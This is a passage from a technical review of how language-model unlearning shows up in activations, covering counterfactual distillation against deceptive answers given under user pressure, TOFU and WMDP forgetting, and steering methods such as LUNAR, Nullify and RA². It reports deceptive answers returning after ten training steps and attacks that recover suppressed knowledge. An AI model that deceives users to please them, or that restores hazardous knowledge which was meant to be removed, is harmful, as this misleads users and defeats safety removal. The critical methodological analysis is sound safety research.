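| 0 | 0 | They crossed to the other side of the neutral prompts |
| 0 | −347 | They moved together with the neutral prompts, and the gap is still 176 |

Only the middle row shows a full reversal. We would expect the top row from the loss, which trains the pressured model to respond as the base model does to the neutral prompt. Layer 56 is near the output, so if the responses match, the activations there probably have to match too, at least in whatever the remaining layers use. Almost any successful training of this kind would then move the activations somewhat towards those for the neutral prompts, whatever caused the deception.

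If the top row is right, the old direction no longer separates the conditions at layer 56, and the probe must be using other directions. A trained probe can do that, so its high accuracy is compatible with all the rows.

### Why the causal role is still open

Tang and Khanna describe the edit as a late counter-shift. They didn't add the direction, remove it or copy activations between runs, so its causal role is untested.

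Counterfactual distillation stopped the deception but also made the models ignore the system prompt, so the shift at layer 56 could come from either change. Measuring activations under PACT would help separate the two, because PACT stops the deception while 99.4% of QwQ's pressured reasoning still mentions the user. A similar shift under PACT would suggest a link to the honest answers, while no shift would make context blindness the more likely explanation. The paper reports activation measurements for counterfactual distillation and some of its variants, but not for PACT.

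Besides, the difference between $c^+$ and $c^-$ is a direction for the context, and the base models don't give way on every pressured question. To get closer to the deception itself, Tang and Khanna trained a probe to predict which questions the base model gives way on. Its AUROC was at most 0.68 on QwQ and 0.58 on R1. They consider this barely above chance and conclude that these activations can't be used to determine whether a precursor of the behaviour survives unlearning. If the probe can't find the precursor before unlearning, its failure to find one afterwards isn't evidence that unlearning removed it. The models may also settle on an answer only after they start reasoning. In the Sydney example, the model comes round to the user's answer while reasoning, so activations partway through the reasoning might predict the behaviour better.

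The study's indirect evidence for the counter-shift comes from relearning. After unlearning, the automatic detector flagged 1.1% of QwQ's answers and 4.9% of R1's. Ten training steps on deceptive answers raised those shares to 65.2% and 82.5%. The same ten examples made the base models give way on only 44% and 31% of the questions where they had held firm. Tang and Khanna suggest that removal is shallow because a few gradient steps cancel the late shift.

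That is plausible, but fast relearning doesn't require it. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) examined models with a steering edit built into their weights. Later fine-tuning brought the behaviour back while cancelling at most 0.79% of the edit, and 0.09% on average across 20 runs. A different change to the weights could still return the activations to their old position. Measuring the layer-56 projection again after the ten steps would test whether this happened.

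Tang and Khanna report the same activation profile when they add an NPO term to the loss. They tried several versions of that term, and the one scaled per token resisted the ten-step attack, leaving flagged answers at 3.3% on QwQ. If they probed that version, the same late shift occurs in a model that relearns quickly and in one that doesn't, so the shift alone can't explain how fast a model relearns.

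A direct test would be to add 347 units of the direction back at layer 56 of the unlearned QwQ and see whether the deception returns. The converse test would be to subtract the same amount in the base model. Both tests would need random directions of equal size for comparison.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, ran a related causal test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They took a prompt that suggested a wrong answer and replaced the model's activations with those from the same question without the suggestion. The model then avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%. Replacing the activations at layer 20 alone raised the rate to 65%, a little over two-fifths of the full gain. A whole layer's activations contain far more than one direction at one token, so a single-direction edit at layer 56 might well achieve less.

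Layer 56 may also be a poor place to intervene. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared four depths in two small models. The differences between base and fine-tuned activations were easiest to interpret in the last layer, but steering with them worked best in the middle layer.

### Similar early layers and stored knowledge

A change in late layers also appears in a study of forgotten facts. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) translated TOFU into four more languages and taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about its invented authors. They then made the models forget two of these authors (1%), mainly by training them to prefer "I don't know" to the true answer.

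Xiang and colleagues gave Qwen the same questions before and after unlearning and compared the activations at the last token. The cosine similarity stayed very high for about the first two-thirds of the layers, though it dropped somewhat more for Chinese, and then fell sharply. They conclude that unlearning mainly changes how the model produces an answer and leaves the stored knowledge largely intact.

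The comparison supports the claim about where activations change most, but it is weak evidence about whether knowledge remains. Xiang and colleagues found in a control that activations for unrelated questions also have high cosines. This is because the activations share a large common component. Suppose that component has length 10, the part specific to each question has length 2, and all these components are perpendicular to each other. Two unrelated questions then have a cosine of $100/104 \approx 0.96$. Unlearning could therefore replace everything specific to a question and still leave a cosine of 0.96 between the activations before and after.

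Fine-tuning can produce this kind of mismatch in practice. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), raw activations kept a cosine similarity above 0.96 with the original model's throughout training, but when a sparse autoencoder broke the activations into features, the similarity fell as low as 0.557. An autoencoder can exaggerate small shifts, because a feature near its threshold may switch on or off, but the raw cosine still misses some changes.

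Xiang and colleagues themselves caution that similarity doesn't measure whether a model retrieves a fact. Their other measurements also complicate the picture of untouched early layers. After scaling every activation to length one, they split each question's shift into a shared part and a part of its own:

$$\Delta_i = g + \varepsilon_i.$$

For most languages, the shared part $g$ had roughly the same size at all depths, and the question-specific part $\varepsilon_i$ grew towards the output. The sharp late divergence is therefore mostly question-specific, so a mean difference averages most of it away.

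They also found that the unlearned model remained far from the original Qwen, which had never seen any of the authors, and took this as a sign that the knowledge was still there. But the unlearned model should still know 198 of the 200 authors, so it should differ from the original Qwen even if it retained nothing about the other two. A model taught only those 198 would be a better comparison. Its early activations might be as similar to those of the model that knew all 200 as the unlearned model's are.

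The steering experiment by Xiang and colleagues is much better evidence. They made a separate model forget different authors, computed the mean shift this caused in its activations, and subtracted that shift from the activations of the unlearned model. This restored about half of the lost performance on Qwen and 90% on Gemma, while random directions restored much less. The direction came from questions about other authors, so it can't have supplied the forgotten facts, and many of those facts must have survived in the weights.

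The intervention may have done more than undo the effect of unlearning. On English questions, they subtracted a vector half as long as Qwen's activation at three consecutive layers. Two activations of equal length with a cosine of 0.98 are only a fifth of that length apart, so in the middle layers the subtraction was probably much larger than needed to reverse the average shift. They also chose the strength and layers using the forgotten questions themselves, to estimate the most an attacker could recover.

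A late divergence also doesn't mean that the late layers work alone. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) points out that a change in late layers may work only on activations from the fine-tuned model's own earlier layers. It proposes running each model's late layers on the early activations of both models. For Tang and Khanna's models, that would mean feeding the base model's early activations under pressure into the unlearned model's late layers. If the answers were still honest, the late layers would be enough to stop the deception without any change in the earlier ones.

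## Forgotten entities, where single prompts may not share one direction

A mean difference describes individual prompts well only if their own differences point in similar directions. In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for questions about named entities such as Harry Potter. They propose it as a sign that a model still holds knowledge it no longer shows in its answers. Their results are good evidence that one direction covers only a small part of what a name adds to a prompt, but much weaker evidence that the agreement indicates retained knowledge.

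### Removing the names

For each question $q_i$, Peleg and colleagues make a copy $a_i$ with invented names in place of the real ones. Harry Potter becomes Alex Ryden, and Hogwarts becomes Crystal Academy. They run one model on both texts and subtract:

$$\Delta_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i).$$

Because the wording is otherwise the same, the subtraction should cancel most of the effect of grammar and leave the effect of the names. It doesn't require the base model, so an auditor who has only the unlearned model can use it.

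Each text also includes the correct answer, and $h$ is the average activation over all the text's tokens, so the model doesn't have to recall anything to produce $\Delta_i$. This means $\Delta_i$ may reflect how the model reads a familiar name more than whether it could have supplied the answer.

### Measuring agreement

The researchers split the differences into ten batches of nine or ten, average each batch and scale the result to length one. This gives ten directions $d_1,\dots,d_{10}$. One measure is the length of their mean,

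$$R = \Bigl\lVert \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_b d_b \Bigr\rVert,$$

which is 1 if they all coincide and about 0.32 if they are mutually perpendicular. Another is the spread $D$, the average squared distance between two of them. It equals $2 - 2\bar c$, where $\bar c$ is their average cosine. A variant uses one minus the average squared cosine.

The entropy measure works on the individual differences. Let $G$ be the matrix of their dot products and $K$ the same matrix divided by the sum of its diagonal. The entropy is

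$$S = -\log_2 \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2,$$

and $2^S$ is roughly the number of directions the differences occupy. For $n$ vectors of length one it equals $n/(1+(n-1)\,\overline{\cos^2})$, where $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine between two different vectors.

Here are the measures for three small sets of vectors:

| Vectors | Length of mean | Spread | Effective number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
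| (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0), (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 1.6 |
| (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) | 0.58 | 2.00 | 3.0 |
| (1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (−1, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 2.67 | 1.0 |

The last row shows why low entropy isn't enough. All three vectors lie on one line, so the effective number is 1, but their mean points in the opposite direction to the third. Squared cosines can't detect this either, because squaring removes the sign.

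Averaging within batches also makes the agreement look higher than it is for single prompts. If two single differences have an average cosine of $c$, the means of two batches of $m$ have a cosine of about

$$\frac{mc}{1+(m-1)c}.$$

With $c = 0.26$ and $m = 10$, this is 0.78. On LLaMA-3-8B, the average cosine was 0.26 between single Harry Potter differences and 0.79 between the batch means.

### Harry Potter and the invented authors

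The first experiment compared 96 questions about the Harry Potter novels with 100 about TOFU's invented authors, on ten chat models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. None of the models could answer any of the TOFU questions. Every measure, averaged over the models, showed more agreement for the Harry Potter questions, and all the differences were statistically significant.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the layer. For each measure, Peleg and colleagues chose the layer where it best separated Harry Potter from TOFU, and they acknowledge that choosing without the labels would separate them less well. The table gives the gap between the two groups in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

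| Measure | Best layer, ten models | Layer at 80% of depth, nine models | Check of batch size, nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus squared cosine | 21.5 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Spread | 18.9 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| Length of mean | 1.7 | 3.3 | 0.7 |

None of the gaps in the last column is statistically significant. With ten batches, $R^2 = 1 - 0.45D$, so the spread and the length of the mean contain the same information. The difference between their effect sizes, 18.9 and 1.7, must therefore come mostly from the choice of layer. At layer 18, where the paper lists values for every model, the squared-cosine measure ranks the two groups in the wrong order on both Qwen2.5 models. The separation is probably real, because it also appears at a fixed layer at 80% of depth, but an effect size of 2 or 3 is more believable than one of 20.

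The values for single prompts matter more for a global direction. Even a subject as famous as Harry Potter is far from having one direction that fits every question about it. The average cosine between the differences for two Harry Potter prompts ranged from 0.12 to 0.33 across the models, so the mean direction accounts for only about 12–33% of the squared length of a typical difference. In nine of the ten models, the entropy corresponds to 12 to 14 effective directions for Harry Potter and 17 to 28 for TOFU.

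### Recognition, frequency and shared replacements

Harry Potter and the invented TOFU authors differ in more than what the model has learned about them, most simply in how their names are replaced. All the Harry Potter questions use the same table of 83 replacements, so "Harry Potter" repeatedly becomes "Alex Ryden". Each TOFU author gets a different replacement, and 100 questions drawn at random from 4,000 about 200 authors should cover nearly 80 of them. Repeating the same swap would make the differences agree even in a model that had learned nothing about either name.

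Peleg and colleagues also tested other Harry Potter questions and questions about Star Wars, and found the same separation from TOFU. The result is therefore less likely to be a fluke of one question set, but these questions also share a small cast of names.

Other results in the paper also give reason to doubt that agreement measures knowledge. Gemma-2B answered the fewest Harry Potter questions correctly (4%) but had the highest agreement ($R = 0.95$), while Qwen2.5-14B answered the most (32%) and had one of the lowest values (0.70). Across all ten models, the rank correlation between accuracy and agreement is about −0.3. No model knew anything about the invented authors, yet their $R$ was 0.55 to 0.77, well above the 0.32 expected from unrelated directions.

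Name recognition is another possible explanation. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (*Do I Know This Entity?*, 2024) asked Gemma 2 models about real basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got them all wrong. Using sparse autoencoders, they found some features that respond to known names and others that respond to unknown names, across all four types. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in the 2B chat model made the model decline nearly every question about unknown entities, and removing the feature's direction from the weights greatly reduced these refusals.

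A model can therefore represent whether it recognises a name separately from any particular fact. Replacing "Harry Potter" with "Alex Ryden" probably switches that signal from known to unknown across many questions, which would add a shared component to the differences. Their agreement could then survive unlearning because the model still recognises Harry Potter's name. A TOFU author is unfamiliar both before and after the replacement, so the signal does not switch.

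Frequency is harder to separate from knowledge, because models learn facts by seeing them often. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied relations such as the one between a country and its capital. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the model's representation of the subject to its representation of the answer, then checked whether editing a subject through this map changed the model's answer as intended. The success rate correlated at 0.82 with how often subject and answer appeared together in the pretraining data. In OLMo-7B, the maps became almost perfectly reliable above roughly 1,000 joint appearances on average. Harry Potter's world is probably well above such thresholds, while the fictional writers in TOFU never appeared in the pretraining data. Merullo and colleagues measured a different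 kind of linear structure, but their result makes frequency a plausible source of the greater agreement.

A cleaner experiment would keep the names fixed and change only the knowledge. With TOFU, researchers can fine-tune a model on the invented authors and measure the agreement before and after, using the same questions and replacements. If agreement rose, the replacements couldn't be the reason, though the model would also have become familiar with the names. Sorting real entities by the model's own answers, as Ferrando and colleagues did, would also be an improvement.

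### Agreement and recovery after unlearning

In the second experiment, Peleg and colleagues tested whether agreement in an unlearned model predicts how much of the knowledge someone can recover. They made LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each forget Harry Potter, Star Wars or William Shakespeare. The five unlearning methods were GA, NPO, RMU, NPO with a term that keeps outputs on retain data stable, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which here trains the model to prefer retain-set answers to forget-set ones. Results are missing for one of the 45 combinations of model, topic and method.

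They then tried to recover the answers by putting worked examples in the prompt, by adding automatically optimised text, and by steering activations. A further test compared the probabilities of forgotten and unrelated answers, and none of the measures predicted its result reliably. For the others, these are some of the rank correlations with success:

| Measure | Worked examples | Optimised text | Steering |
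|---|---|---|---|
| Length of mean (higher means more agreement) | +0.51 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Entropy of the differences (higher means less) | −0.22 | +0.22 | +0.48 |
| Entropy of the unsubtracted activations | +0.05 | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Only the largest value in each column is statistically significant. More agreement goes with more recovery from worked examples, while more scatter goes with more recovery from optimised text and steering. Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples need one coherent direction, whereas optimised text and steering can use many. They say they inferred this from the correlations and haven't tested it. In a second set of retrained models, another measure of scatter had a correlation of −0.45 with steering success, so the sign of the correlation depends on the measure of scatter as well as the recovery method.

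The result for worked examples is the most stable, but there was very little recovery to predict. The score is the gain in accuracy over a baseline on 25 questions. It was zero in 23 of the 44 runs and never more than three questions above or below zero.

Much of the correlation also comes from differences between the subjects. Shakespeare had the highest agreement in all three models before any unlearning, and 10 of the 15 runs with a positive gain are Shakespeare runs. Recalculating from the published values gives the same overall correlation of 0.51, but the correlation within a single subject is only about 0.2 for Harry Potter and Shakespeare and 0.3 for Star Wars. With 14 or 15 runs per subject, correlations that small could easily be chance. The measure is therefore little help to an auditor who wants to know whether one method removed Harry Potter more thoroughly than another.

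### The runs where RMU changed almost nothing

Peleg and colleagues write that RMU shifts agreement more noticeably than GA or DPO. The individual runs support this only on Qwen. Overlap below means ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's wording the model reproduces on forget-set questions.

| Model and subject | Length of mean, base → RMU | Overlap, base → RMU |
|---|---|---|
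| LLaMA-2, Harry Potter | 0.878 → 0.878 | 0.131 → 0.131 |
| LLaMA-2, Star Wars | 0.876 → 0.875 | 0.152 → 0.143 |
| LLaMA-2, Shakespeare | 0.911 → 0.908 | 0.090 → 0.100 |
| LLaMA-3, Harry Potter | 0.856 → 0.856 | 0.062 → 0.063 |
| LLaMA-3, Star Wars | 0.873 → 0.871 | 0.113 → 0.123 |
| LLaMA-3, Shakespeare | 0.901 → 0.902 | 0.068 → 0.072 |
| Qwen2.5, Star Wars | 0.866 → 0.783 | 0.098 → 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5, Shakespeare | 0.907 → 0.875 | 0.080 → 0.082 |

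The training probably had almost no effect in the LLaMA rows, because the answers didn't change. Suppression would have changed the answers while leaving the knowledge intact inside. The paper counts a run as successful if the overlap is below 0.10 and performance on retain data holds up. All five RMU runs that passed already had an overlap below 0.10 before unlearning.

These runs also cast doubt on the recovery test that uses optimised text. It succeeded on every question in the six LLaMA models trained with RMU and on none in their base models, though the trained and base models otherwise behave almost identically, so at least one of those sets of scores can't be a fair measure of what the models know.

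With GA on Qwen, by contrast, $R$ rose from 0.87 to 0.94 even though the model no longer reproduced any of the Harry Potter answers and worked examples recovered none of them. Agreement should not have risen if it tracked usable knowledge.

### What agreement implies for a global direction

There is better evidence that agreement matters for steering. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed mean differences for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals for behaviours whose individual differences aligned well with the mean. It moved about a third of all test prompts in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Braun adds in his thesis that the mean stabilises with fewer examples when agreement is high.

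Measuring the length of the mean difference does not replace checking whether single prompts share a direction. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between this length and how well steering worked across 50 behaviours.

Even when single prompts agree with their mean direction, that mean may be only one of several directions that produce the effect. Braun and colleagues also computed steering vectors from the same examples with different prompt formats. The cosines between these vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet on average the vectors steered about equally well.

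Low agreement also doesn't rule out a global direction, because later layers may respond only to the small part that all the prompts share, as in the earlier averaging example. Peleg and colleagues' steering test can't determine whether this holds for forgotten entities, because it uses a separate vector for each question and never the average.

Their differences are also between two prompts in one model, whereas an unlearning direction compares two models on the same prompt. The agreement measures would apply equally well to the shift from base to unlearned model. A researcher could then subtract the mean shift in one run and each prompt's own shift in another, and compare how many answers each restores. If the mean restored nearly as many, a global direction would be a good summary of the suppression, even if the individual shifts pointed in very different directions.

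## Unlearning methods that push activations along a mean difference

Developers can also use a mean difference to cause forgetting. If adding a vector to the activations on forget-set prompts makes a model decline to answer, they can train the weights to add that vector or add it directly whenever the model runs. Methods built this way do well on unlearning benchmarks. Their success shows that the vector is enough to change the answer at the strength used. But quite different vectors can also be enough, and in one experiment a random vector was.

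### LUNAR

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, start from prompts that the model already declines. These are either harmful requests, which it refuses because of its safety training, or 200 questions about made-up countries, creatures and laws, which it says it can't answer. The method then works as follows:

1. Average the activations over the declined prompts, average them over the forget set, and subtract: $r = \mu_{\rm declined} - \mu_{\rm forget}$.
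2. Pick the layer where the shift makes the replies most similar to "I don't have access to this information" and least similar to complaints that a request is dangerous.
3. For every forget-set token, set the target to the original activation plus $r$. For every retain-set token, set it to the original activation.
4. Train one matrix in that layer towards these targets and freeze all other weights.

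The matrix is the down-projection, the last step of the MLP, and the activations here are the MLP's output.

The three forget-set activations from earlier, $(1,0)$, $(2,1)$ and $(0,2)$, have mean $(1,1)$. If the declined prompts average $(1,7)$, then $r = (0,6)$ and the targets are $(1,6)$, $(2,7)$ and $(0,8)$. Unlike RMU's single target, these keep all the differences between prompts, so if a model reached them exactly, subtracting $(0,6)$ would recover the original activations.

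Shen and colleagues tested the method on PISTOL, a dataset of 20 invented contracts with 20 questions about each. Their main measure is

$$100\sqrt{F^2 + (1-R)^2},$$

where $F$ and $R$ are the shares of the reference answers' words that the model reproduces on forget and retain questions. Lower is better. LUNAR scored between 5.9 and 7.8 on three 7-billion-parameter models. The best alternative, DPO training towards "I don't know" answers, scored between 22.8 and 24.6. On TOFU the advantage over the best alternative was smaller, and on Llama2-7B it nearly vanished (14.9 against 15.2).

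Models retrained without the forgotten contracts scored only 26.1 to 34.1 on PISTOL. When asked for a contract's effective date, a retrained model makes one up, and such guesses sometimes share words with the right answer. LUNAR's model replies that it can't determine the date. That is probably the better reply for a user, but it means a model can score higher by declining to answer than by resembling a model that never saw the data.

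In another test, Shen and colleagues made the base models forget common facts, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The models reproduced none of the forgotten answers, whether the declined prompts used to compute the vector were harmful requests or unanswerable questions. The two vectors may overlap substantially, since both subtract the same forget-set mean. Still, the researchers chose where to push the activations, and both choices worked, so the vector can't be taken to show where the model stores the facts.

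### What LUNAR adds to the weights

Shen and colleagues also derive a formula for the best matrix under a squared version of the loss. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, it simplifies to

$$W' = W + r\,g^{\top}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad W'x = Wx + (g\cdot x)\,r,$$

where $x$ is the input to the matrix and $g$ is a linear probe, fitted by least squares to give 1 on forget-set tokens and 0 on retain-set tokens. The probe $g$ is the trigger and $r$ is the vector the model writes when the trigger fires. The old matrix $W$ is still there in full, with one term added to it. Plain gradient descent from $W$ also produces only changes of this form. An optimiser that rescales each weight's update separately, such as Adam, would only roughly keep to it.

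This suggests that subtracting $r$ at the trained layers could undo LUNAR. Shen and colleagues tried this, and they also tried skipping those layers and rounding the weights to 4 bits. The table shows the share of words in the forgotten answers that the models reproduced on PISTOL.

| Model | After LUNAR | Vector subtracted | Layers skipped | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.007 | 0.000 | 0.117 | 0.167 |
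| Gemma-7B | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.150 | 0.060 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.012 | 0.160 | 0.115 | 0.000 |

Subtraction mostly fails to recover the knowledge. Shen and colleagues suggest that the loss never quite reaches zero, so subtraction doesn't exactly restore the original activations, and that recalling facts requires enough precision for a small error to prevent it. If so, the failure is due to imperfect training and is little evidence of whether the knowledge is gone. A score of exactly zero could also mean that the attack turned the text into gibberish. Testing retain-set questions under the same subtraction would help rule this out.

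Directional ablation would be a better test than subtraction. Suppose $g\cdot x$ is 0.6 on one token and 1.4 on another. Subtracting $r$ then leaves errors of $-0.4r$ and $+0.4r$, and it leaves an error of $-r$ on a token where the trigger didn't fire. Removing the component along $r$ from the MLP's output deletes the added term whatever the value of $g\cdot x$. The only other thing this removes is the base model's own component along $r$, which a researcher could reset to its mean in the base model.

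The low scores after skipping layers are also hard to interpret, because skipping removes everything else those layers compute. Shen and colleagues attribute the small rise to single matching words and lucky guesses on two-way questions. The natural comparison would be the original model with the same layers skipped.

### Nullify

*Nullify* leaves the weights alone and adds a vector while the model reads the prompt. For each forget-set question, the frozen model reads the question followed by its memorised answer, then the same question followed by "I don't know". The vector is the difference between the mean activations at the last token:

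$$r = \mu_{\rm answer} - \mu_{\rm don't\ know}.$$

The paper calls this a signature of memorisation, but a model that had never learned the answers would also have different activations after reading an answer than after reading "I don't know", because the texts differ. Computing the same vector in a retrained model would show how much of $r$ depends on memorisation.

The second ingredient limits the effect to forget-set questions. Nullify takes the last-token activations of a large collection of prompts it should leave alone and discards the quarter of all directions in which those activations are largest. It then fits a linear map from what remains of the forget-set activations to $r$. Because every forget-set question has the same target, the map reduces to a linear score $g$ multiplied by $r$:

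$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,(g\cdot h_{\rm last})\,r,$$

with $\alpha = -2$, at every token $t$ of the prompt and in ten layers. This is the same form as LUNAR's weight change, a linear trigger and a fixed vector. The prompt affects how much of $r$ the method adds in each layer, but never the direction.

Suppose the retained prompts have activations $(4,0)$ and $(7,0)$, and the forget-set prompts $(5,1)$ and $(6,1)$. Discarding the first coordinate leaves 0 for the retained prompts and 1 for the others, so a score based only on the second coordinate triggers the push on every forget-set prompt and no retained prompt. Real retained activations also vary slightly in the directions that Nullify keeps, so the protection is approximate. Still, without this step, the model's utility on TOFU fell from 0.62 to 0.36 at a strength of −0.3, and to 0.01 at −1.0.

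The paper compares Nullify on Llama-2-7B with other methods, including SimNPO (a version of NPO that doesn't need the original model) and its own rerun of LUNAR. Forget quality is the p-value of a test that compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model with those of a retrained one. The truth ratio compares the probability of wrong answers with that of the right one. In TOFU, a p-value above 0.05 counts as a pass.

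| Method | Forget quality, 5% forgotten | Utility | Forget quality, 10% forgotten | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| LUNAR | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Nullify | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Nullify's clearest advantage is that it preserves utility on both splits. The advantage is smaller on Qwen3-8B, where the overlap with reference answers on retained questions fell from 0.999 to 0.801.

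### How well a random vector works

*Nullify* also reports a control in which replacing $r$ with a random vector of the same length lowered forget quality from 0.965 to 0.466 and left utility at 0.60. The paper describes this as halving forget quality and concludes that the direction carries the forget signal.

A p-value is a poor scale for that comparison. The test depends on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions of truth ratios. With the 5% split's 200 questions on each side, a p-value of 0.965 corresponds to a gap of 5 percentage points and 0.466 to a gap of 8.5. The random vector therefore does worse by the equivalent of about seven questions, but it still passes TOFU's test comfortably. By the same calculation, LUNAR, Nullify and SimNPO differ by at most three questions on this split. Nullify's figure also comes from the settings where forget quality peaked in the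 paper's own sweeps.

Most of the selective effect must then come from the trigger, because the random vector was applied with the same trigger. RMU's selectivity also comes from its trigger. The chosen direction probably still affects what the model writes instead of the answer. With Nullify's vector, the model replies that the text doesn't provide the information.

### Plain and perpendicular mean differences

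Turani and colleagues use a small sentence encoder outside the model to decide when to steer. The encoder compares the user's question with each cluster of forget-set documents, and steering starts only if the cosine similarity reaches 0.55. They then subtract a vector from the activation and rescale the result to the activation's original length, so that only the direction changes.

They compared two ways of computing that vector. Let $f$ be the mean activation of the matching forget-set clusters and $k$ the retain-set mean. The plain version is $f - k$. The perpendicular version removes everything that points along $k$:

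$$f - \frac{f\cdot k}{\lVert k\rVert^2}\,k.$$

The two versions gave nearly identical forgetting and utility at every strength. But at high strength, the plain version made the text incoherent sooner on the 1B and 3B Llama models. Turani and colleagues say this is because the plain difference keeps components shared by forget-set and retain-set text, which fluent writing also depends on.

Subtracting the means does cancel whatever they share equally. Write $f = ak + w$, with $w$ perpendicular to $k$. The plain difference is $(a-1)k + w$ and the perpendicular one is $w$, so the two are equal when $a = 1$. If $k$ has length 10, $w$ has length 2 and $a$ is 1.1, the plain difference has a component of length 1 along $k$, which accounts for a fifth of its squared length. A small mismatch along $k$ can therefore make up a good part of the push. That part seems to contribute mainly damage, since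 forgetting is the same without it. The choice between the two differences matters less at the strengths of 0.2 to 0.3 that Turani and colleagues use on Llama in their main experiments.

With those settings, the method passed TOFU's forget-quality test when the model had to forget 1% of the authors (0.77 on the 1B model and 0.92 on the 3B model) but failed it at 5% (0.001 and 0.004). It lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.1% to 26.5%, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

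Turani and colleagues also kept the trigger but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse. Forget quality was only 0.003 on the 1% split, which they take to show the difference between a guardrail and effective unlearning. But with the refusal instruction, the answers still overlapped with the forgotten ones by 0.80, compared with 0.50 under steering, so the model seems to have largely ignored the instruction. Steering with a random vector on the same trigger would be a more informative control, given how well a random vector worked in *Nullify*.

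### Pushing away and pulling towards retained text

If quite different directions can cause forgetting, the choice between them may matter more for the model's other behavior than for the forgetting itself. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested this with harmless questions close to the forgotten subject. In their hardest test, they put a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer.

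RA² collects 5,000 reference activations, called anchors, from retain-set text and trains the model to pull each forget-set token's activation towards a weighted mixture of its three nearest anchors. The direction of the pull therefore varies from token to token rather than following a mean difference. A second loss term keeps the next layer's activations on retain-set text close to the original model's. Reversing the sign of the first term pushes the forget-set activations away from the anchors.

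| Zephyr-7B accuracy (%) | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 55.9 |
| Pull towards anchors | 29.3 | 27.3 | 56.6 | 43.0 |
| Push away from anchors | 29.5 | 26.3 | 57.1 | 24.0 |

Pulling and pushing reduced WMDP accuracy about equally, and pushing left ordinary MMLU accuracy slightly higher. But the pushed model did no better than guessing on harmless questions that followed a hazardous one, while the pulled model kept most of its accuracy there. Ling and colleagues also rotated the update in steps from pulling towards pushing. Forgetting improved and ordinary MMLU accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on questions close to the forgotten subject fell sharply. Changing the strength of the push didn't prevent that fall, so the direction itself seems to matter.

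RMU has a similar weakness. In the main comparison, it averaged 29.5% over ten training runs on the MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, while RA² averaged 42.2%. An RMU model could name the pigment that makes plants green, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a passage about biosecurity.

More precise destinations also helped preserve accuracy on the same test, which fell from 43.0% to 37.7% when Ling and colleagues used 16 nearest anchors instead of three, and also when they used only 512 anchors in total. Forgetting hardly changed in either case. A single mean difference moves every token in the same direction, which is even less precise, so one might expect it to do more damage to nearby knowledge. These experiments didn't include one, and LUNAR and Nullify would need to be run on the same test to find out.

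### What successful steering proves

As with any steering test, success shows only that the push is enough to produce the effect at the strength used. It doesn't show that the model stored the knowledge along $r$, or that the knowledge is gone.

Nullify and gated redirection leave the knowledge in the model. Neither method changes any weights, so switching it off restores the original model, as both papers acknowledge. Even so, some benchmark scores make the knowledge look absent. Both methods pass TOFU's forget-quality test on some splits and come close to the ideal privacy score on MUSE-News, a benchmark of real news articles. This score measures how easily an attacker can tell from the model's probabilities that it trained on the forgotten articles. A retrained model scores 0 and the original −98.7, while Nullify scores −5.2 and gated redirection −1.0. Because methods that delete nothing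 can achieve these scores, the scores can't certify deletion.

The steered models' answers also contain traces of information the models retain. With Nullify, answers to 25% of plain TOFU questions still contained a phrase from the correct answer, compared with 8.5% for the retrained model. Turani and colleagues give the example of an invented author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The steered 3B model's answer described the mother as the florist and the father as a chef, and the 8B model's answer gave both occupations correctly.

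Steering can also leave traces by suppressing too much. On fill-in and multiple-choice prompts, the retrained model answered correctly 21% of the time, partly by guessing, while the model with Nullify did so only 3% of the time. Turani and colleagues ran five attacks that try to tell forgotten text from text the model had never seen. Before steering, the AUROC was about 1.00. With steering, it fell to about 0.25 in four of the attacks because the forgotten answers had become less probable than unseen ones. An attacker who reverses the guesses would therefore get an AUROC of about 0.75.

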